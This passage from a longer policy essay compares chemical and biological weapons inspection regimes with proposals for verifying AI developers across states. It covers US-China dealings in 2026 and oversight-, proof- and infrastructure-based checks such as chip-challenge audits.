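A home state may shield even an honest developer from foreign inspectors to protect trade secrets or military work. It may also hesitate to punish a developer it depends on for intelligence or economic growth. The hardest case is a developer that breaks an agreement because its government told it to. Leniency for companies that report themselves would be useless in that case, because an agency that forgives a fine still cannot protect the company from its own government.

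### How inspectors visit private chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the best example of an international agency that regularly inspects private companies. It checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban that took effect in 1997. Its inspectors have to visit ordinary factories because ink makers use an ingredient of mustard gas and some pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents.

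A chemical company reports to its own government, which sends the OPCW a national declaration. The treaty puts this duty on "each State Party", and the OPCW uses the same phrase in its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Forecasts are due 60 or 90 days before the year begins, depending on the chemical.

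The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, but it also covers plants that make none of them, because such plants might be able to switch to making weapons. With a few exceptions, a state must declare any site that produced more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for large data centres whose owners say they train nothing dangerous.

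The OPCW chooses which plants to visit, without having to suspect anyone, and usually gives the government two to five days' notice. The American Chemical Society calls these routine inspections "cooperative events", in which inspectors check the contents of declarations. By June 2014, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared.

For 2024 and 2025, the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year. If these were spread evenly over 5,000 sites, each site would be visited about once every 25 years. In the simple inspection game, a 4% annual chance of a visit and a penalty of 100 deter only gains of up to 4. Riskier plants are inspected more often, but routine visits are much better at keeping ordinary companies careful than at deterring a government.

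Chemical companies worried that inspectors would expose their trade secrets, so the negotiators devised managed access, a set of limits on what inspectors can see. Staff may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and they can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is legal.

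Covering control panels works in chemical inspections because a sample can still reveal a nerve agent. Looking around a data centre reveals much less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. If a developer covered its screens, an inspector without those tools would have almost nothing to inspect.

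### The inspection nobody requests

A state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, though it can keep the team outside the perimeter for several days. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* explains that the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request by a three-quarters majority.

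No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, which Iran denied, but never asked for an inspection. A government that asks for one may expose its intelligence sources, and it will look foolish if the team finds nothing. It may also provoke a request to inspect its own secret sites. The OPCW is in a similar position to the Australian regulators Ayres and Braithwaite described, who had enormous powers they hardly ever used. Nobody can tell how many violations the unused power has deterred.

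The Chemical Weapons Convention has not deterred every government that joined it. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in March 2017. More frequent inspections of the world's paint and pesticide factories would not have stopped Syria, because its government had its own weapons programme.

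Chemical companies helped to write the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention by advising the negotiators on confidentiality and opening plants for trial inspections. The American trade association behind Responsible Care later urged the Senate to ratify the treaty. It had a commercial motive, because countries that joined would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that didn't. An association that policed its own members weakly could still help to design inspections that governments then carried out. AI developers could also help to design inspections, for instance by letting inspectors practise on an old model.

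The American government was warier than the industry. Its law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The power to refuse resembles the exemption the United States kept from the nuclear inspections introduced after Iraq. The size of a country's chemical industry also affects its chances of a seat on the Executive Council. If an AI agency copied that rule, the states with the most developers to protect would help decide whom it inspected.

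*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) calls the precedents of the Chemical Weapons Convention and its agency, the OPCW, discouraging. That seems right for determined states but too harsh for companies, since the OPCW has made thousands of visits without turning the chemical industry against it. The record supports routine, cooperative inspection of commercial AI developers, but it offers much less hope of catching a state laboratory.

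### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, but its members never created an agency to check compliance. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would have added one. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared certain laboratories and factories, the agency would have visited some of them at random, and members could have requested investigations of suspected violations.

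In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol. The US negotiator told the other delegations that it would do little to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks broke down the following month.

American drug companies had opposed random visits. A visitor might learn how a company grows a valuable microbe, and even a speck of the product could give away the microbe itself, because it reproduces. Managed access had reassured chemical companies, but it is less reassuring against this risk. Drug makers also feared that an unresolved question from an inspector would damage their reputation.

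The security objection concerned the government's own work. That September, The New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials considered the projects legal because their purpose was defensive. An inspector would have had trouble telling a defensive copy from an offensive one, and the government would have had to explain the copy to foreigners.

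There were good reasons to doubt that the protocol would work, even if those doubts also served as an excuse. The same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a country that cheats can destroy its stock and regrow it from a vial. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. Inspectors who treated Biopreparat's managers as partners would have been asking for help from people under orders to deceive them.

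AI has features of both industries. A model's files are like a microbe, because anyone who copies them has the whole product. The large computing clusters needed to train the most capable models are more like chemical plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. An agency would therefore probably find it easier to agree on visits to count chips than on visits to examine models.

The contrast between the treaties does not prove that industry support decides the outcome, because in 2001 the drug companies and the American government both objected, and the technical problems were worse for biological weapons than for chemical ones. But an AI agency that needs a treaty would be wise to settle the confidentiality rules with developers before governments vote on the treaty.

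### Partners at home, suspects abroad

Some proposals would treat developers differently depending on their country. Friendly states would work with their own companies and use inspections and export controls to watch everyone else's.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, links four institutions:

1. Each government regulates the developers on its territory, eventually with approval before large training runs.
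2. An International AI Agency sets common safeguards and monitors the national regulators.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement denies advanced AI chips to any state whose rules the agency has not certified.
4. The United States, its allies and their companies carry out the largest training runs together at well-protected sites.

Belfield thinks international oversight could concentrate on five to ten companies. The supply chain also helps, since many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each item that the main nuclear export group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He admits this approach would be less attractive if developers needed less computing power or could spread training over many sites.

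The agency would mostly judge regulators, much as the OPCW relies on national declarations. Belfield sees the joint project as more legitimate and less adversarial than one run by a single state or company. His plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase, when the partners could already have a large lead.

Zelikow and his co-authors, who include Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, propose a defence coalition built around the American and British AI institutes. Companies would be partners because governments cannot match their money and staff. The coalition's evaluators would not regulate the industry. They would keep their distance from regulators so that companies could share secrets with the evaluators, who could still pass on relevant information.

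China would stay outside this inner circle, but it could join a wider group of countries that supply AI chips and services, and take part in discussions of common safety problems. Zelikow and colleagues compare this to the way nuclear allies plan their defence together and also belong to a broader export-control group.

A rival would have good reason to object to the coalition's work, because the coalition's evaluators would train models specifically for their ability to cause terrible harm, to find out what an enemy might do. Zelikow and colleagues call this a morally challenging necessity and compare it to handling dangerous germs to make vaccines. A Chinese official might see it as a weapons programme described as defensive, as foreign inspectors might have seen the copied Soviet bomb.

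The earlier race between two developers shows why a rival government should reject this asymmetry. Each developer gets 5 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other loses 1. Suppose an agency fines the Chinese developer 3 for racing but doesn't fine the allied one. The Chinese developer will be careful and the allied one will race, so the Chinese developer will lose 1. Without an agreement, both would race and it would gain 1, so its government should refuse to sign. If the fine applied to both developers, both would be careful and get 5.

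The allies could still win the rival over by offering benefits worth more than 2 or by imposing a penalty greater than 2 for refusing. Belfield's plan does both, since the agency would share the benefits of AI and the chip agreement would penalize states that stayed out. This might persuade a country that can't make advanced chips, but it would work less well on China. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, attributes the American lead mainly to computing capacity and describes China as determined to close that gap.

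Nearly every country accepted an unequal bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. But those five include the United States, Russia and China, so the treaty never required one great power to disarm under inspection while its main rivals stayed armed.

Commentators in both countries have objected to one-sided rules. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises safety standards that American institutions set for American companies (*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident the other is also constrained. The Oxford researchers add that a state may refuse to bind its own companies unless its rivals are bound too.

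Developers can make the asymmetry worse by taking sides. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Many people in democracies would agree, but a Chinese negotiator would hardly accept Anthropic's word about its own models as neutral evidence.

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would instead lead the coalition together, so both would be suspects. That removes the objection about unequal treatment, but it also requires each government to let the other check the companies it relies on most.

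### Washington and its developers in 2026

In June 2026, the American government treated Anthropic as both a contractor and a danger within a few weeks. Goldstein cites reports that about six of the company's engineers were working on offensive cyber operations inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Soon afterwards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security reasons. That order led to the 18-day worldwide shutdown.

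Most international inspectors would have been foreign nationals, so unless Washington had made an exception for them, they could not have tested those models while the order was in force, even if Anthropic had been willing to let them in. An international overseer cannot rely much on a developer's cooperation if the developer's government can end it suddenly.

The dispute began with a way to get past the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Companies and officials had not agreed how serious such a weakness must be before the government steps in. A person familiar with the case told Axios that an agreed severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. An international agency would need such a scale even more, because a state could otherwise describe a trade dispute as a safety emergency.

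A presidential order that June gave officials until 1 August to produce a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI had meanwhile negotiated the wide release of GPT-5.6 with the government. Sam Altman called the process very productive, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. In October, a Lawfare analysis described the arrangement as licensing in practice.

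The framework gives outsiders little to rely on. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so a foreign government cannot tell whether American officials test models strictly or approve them with little scrutiny. The officials may also lack the money to test models properly. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has $15 million, but Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that it needs $84 million a year for its assigned work.

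The clearest case of developers partnering only with their own government concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, they said they had promptly told the American government and worked closely with it on what to disclose and when. They also said the flaws did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

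The New York Times reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency denied it was holding back AI. The companies announced no pause in their statement and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the administration and the companies coordinating their messages after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

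For the United States, this safety partnership worked roughly as its advocates hope. The developers reported a serious hazard before anyone else found it, and both companies moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings, which is sensible when a full description could help a thief.

Other countries use the same internet, but the statement mentions no other government, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Nothing published suggests that the NSA exploited the flaws. But the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so other governments have reason to ask how long it knew about them before they did. An international agency that relied on the home state to pass on such a report would depend on a government that could gain from delaying it.

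### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a formal dialogue on AI between the two governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the United States did not initially issue a matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's ambassador spoke more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off.

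Terrorists and criminals are a convenient first subject because neither government has to accuse the other. In September, officials agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi then spent three days at the White House, where AI was again a major subject (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). By late November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) was describing both a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents.

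The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said there was agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A government could endorse either phrase without any developer changing what it does.

An incident channel is more concrete, but it connects governments. A warning reaches the other government only if the developer notices the incident and tells its own government, and that government decides to pass it on. If each step happens 70% of the time, the other government hears about 34% of incidents. The last step is the least certain when the incident involves a military project or embarrasses a favoured company.

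*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, would include industry representatives in the working groups. They could explain an incident faster than diplomats could, though each delegation would still speak for its state. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a more modest course, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country mainly improves the safety of its own AI. Neither country would have to open its developers to the other, but each would have little proof of what the other had done.

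Direct cooperation between developers is difficult even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. An American and a Chinese company would face the same commercial worries, and either government could forbid the exchange.

### Three ways to check a rival's developer

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could go further. It discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Existing proposals suggest what each type would involve and how far an overseer would have to trust the developer.

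| Approach | What the overseer examines | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Documents, safety tests, staff interviews and auditors' reports | That the developer and its government reveal the relevant models, records and people |
| Proof-based | Cryptographic evidence that a particular computation took place | That the developer used the right model and data, and that the hardware is secure |
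| Infrastructure-based | Chips, data centres, electricity and network traffic | That the monitoring devices work and the list of chips is complete |

A government might claim that nobody in its country has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without declaring it. Under oversight-based verification, the national regulator would question developers and read their records, and foreign officials would review the regulator's work. This form of verification needs the most trust, because a regulator under government orders could prepare the records and choose the witnesses. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the narrower point that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Protected whistleblowers would help, but an engineer who exposed a secret state project could face a treason charge.

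Proof-based verification replaces some of this trust with mathematics. As Lawfare explains, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, then gives the other side the result and evidence that it ran the right program on the right data. The other side never sees the data. Like Confidential Computing, this method could let a developer prove that a model had passed a safety test without handing over the model.

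A proof covers only the computations that the developer chooses to declare, so a valid proof about one model reveals nothing about a second model in another building. Overseers who rely on proofs need little trust in the developer's account of a declared computation, but they still need a great deal of trust that it declared every computation. The Oxford researchers think that the technology can already handle low-sensitivity information on a limited scale, but that the most sensitive work would require serious investment in secure data centres.

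Infrastructure-based verification is better at detecting undeclared work, because training a large model takes a lot of hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, 30,000 chips need about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. An overseer that knows where the chips are can look for that much unexplained activity. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a hidden training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of legitimate work.

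This approach hardly depends on the developer's honesty, so it is the most suitable for overseeing a company acting under state orders. It does depend on who built the devices and whether anyone smuggled chips past the register. It cannot show whether a model is safe, so an overseer would still need some cooperation from the developer.

Harack and colleagues, who estimated that data-centre rules are about five years of serious work away, also found that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology. Shih and colleagues are also cautious about timing, because the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need to be tested in practice with authorities and companies. Dong and the Lawfare article both favour cryptographic evidence over promises, so the same tools have at least some support in both countries.

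Lawfare describes a pilot of such techniques by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The British institute and the American company had little reason to deceive each other. In a harder trial, an American and a Chinese developer would each prove a fact about an old, publicly available model, while engineers from the other country tried to fake the proof. Neither side would risk revealing secrets, and both would learn whether the method withstands deliberate cheating.
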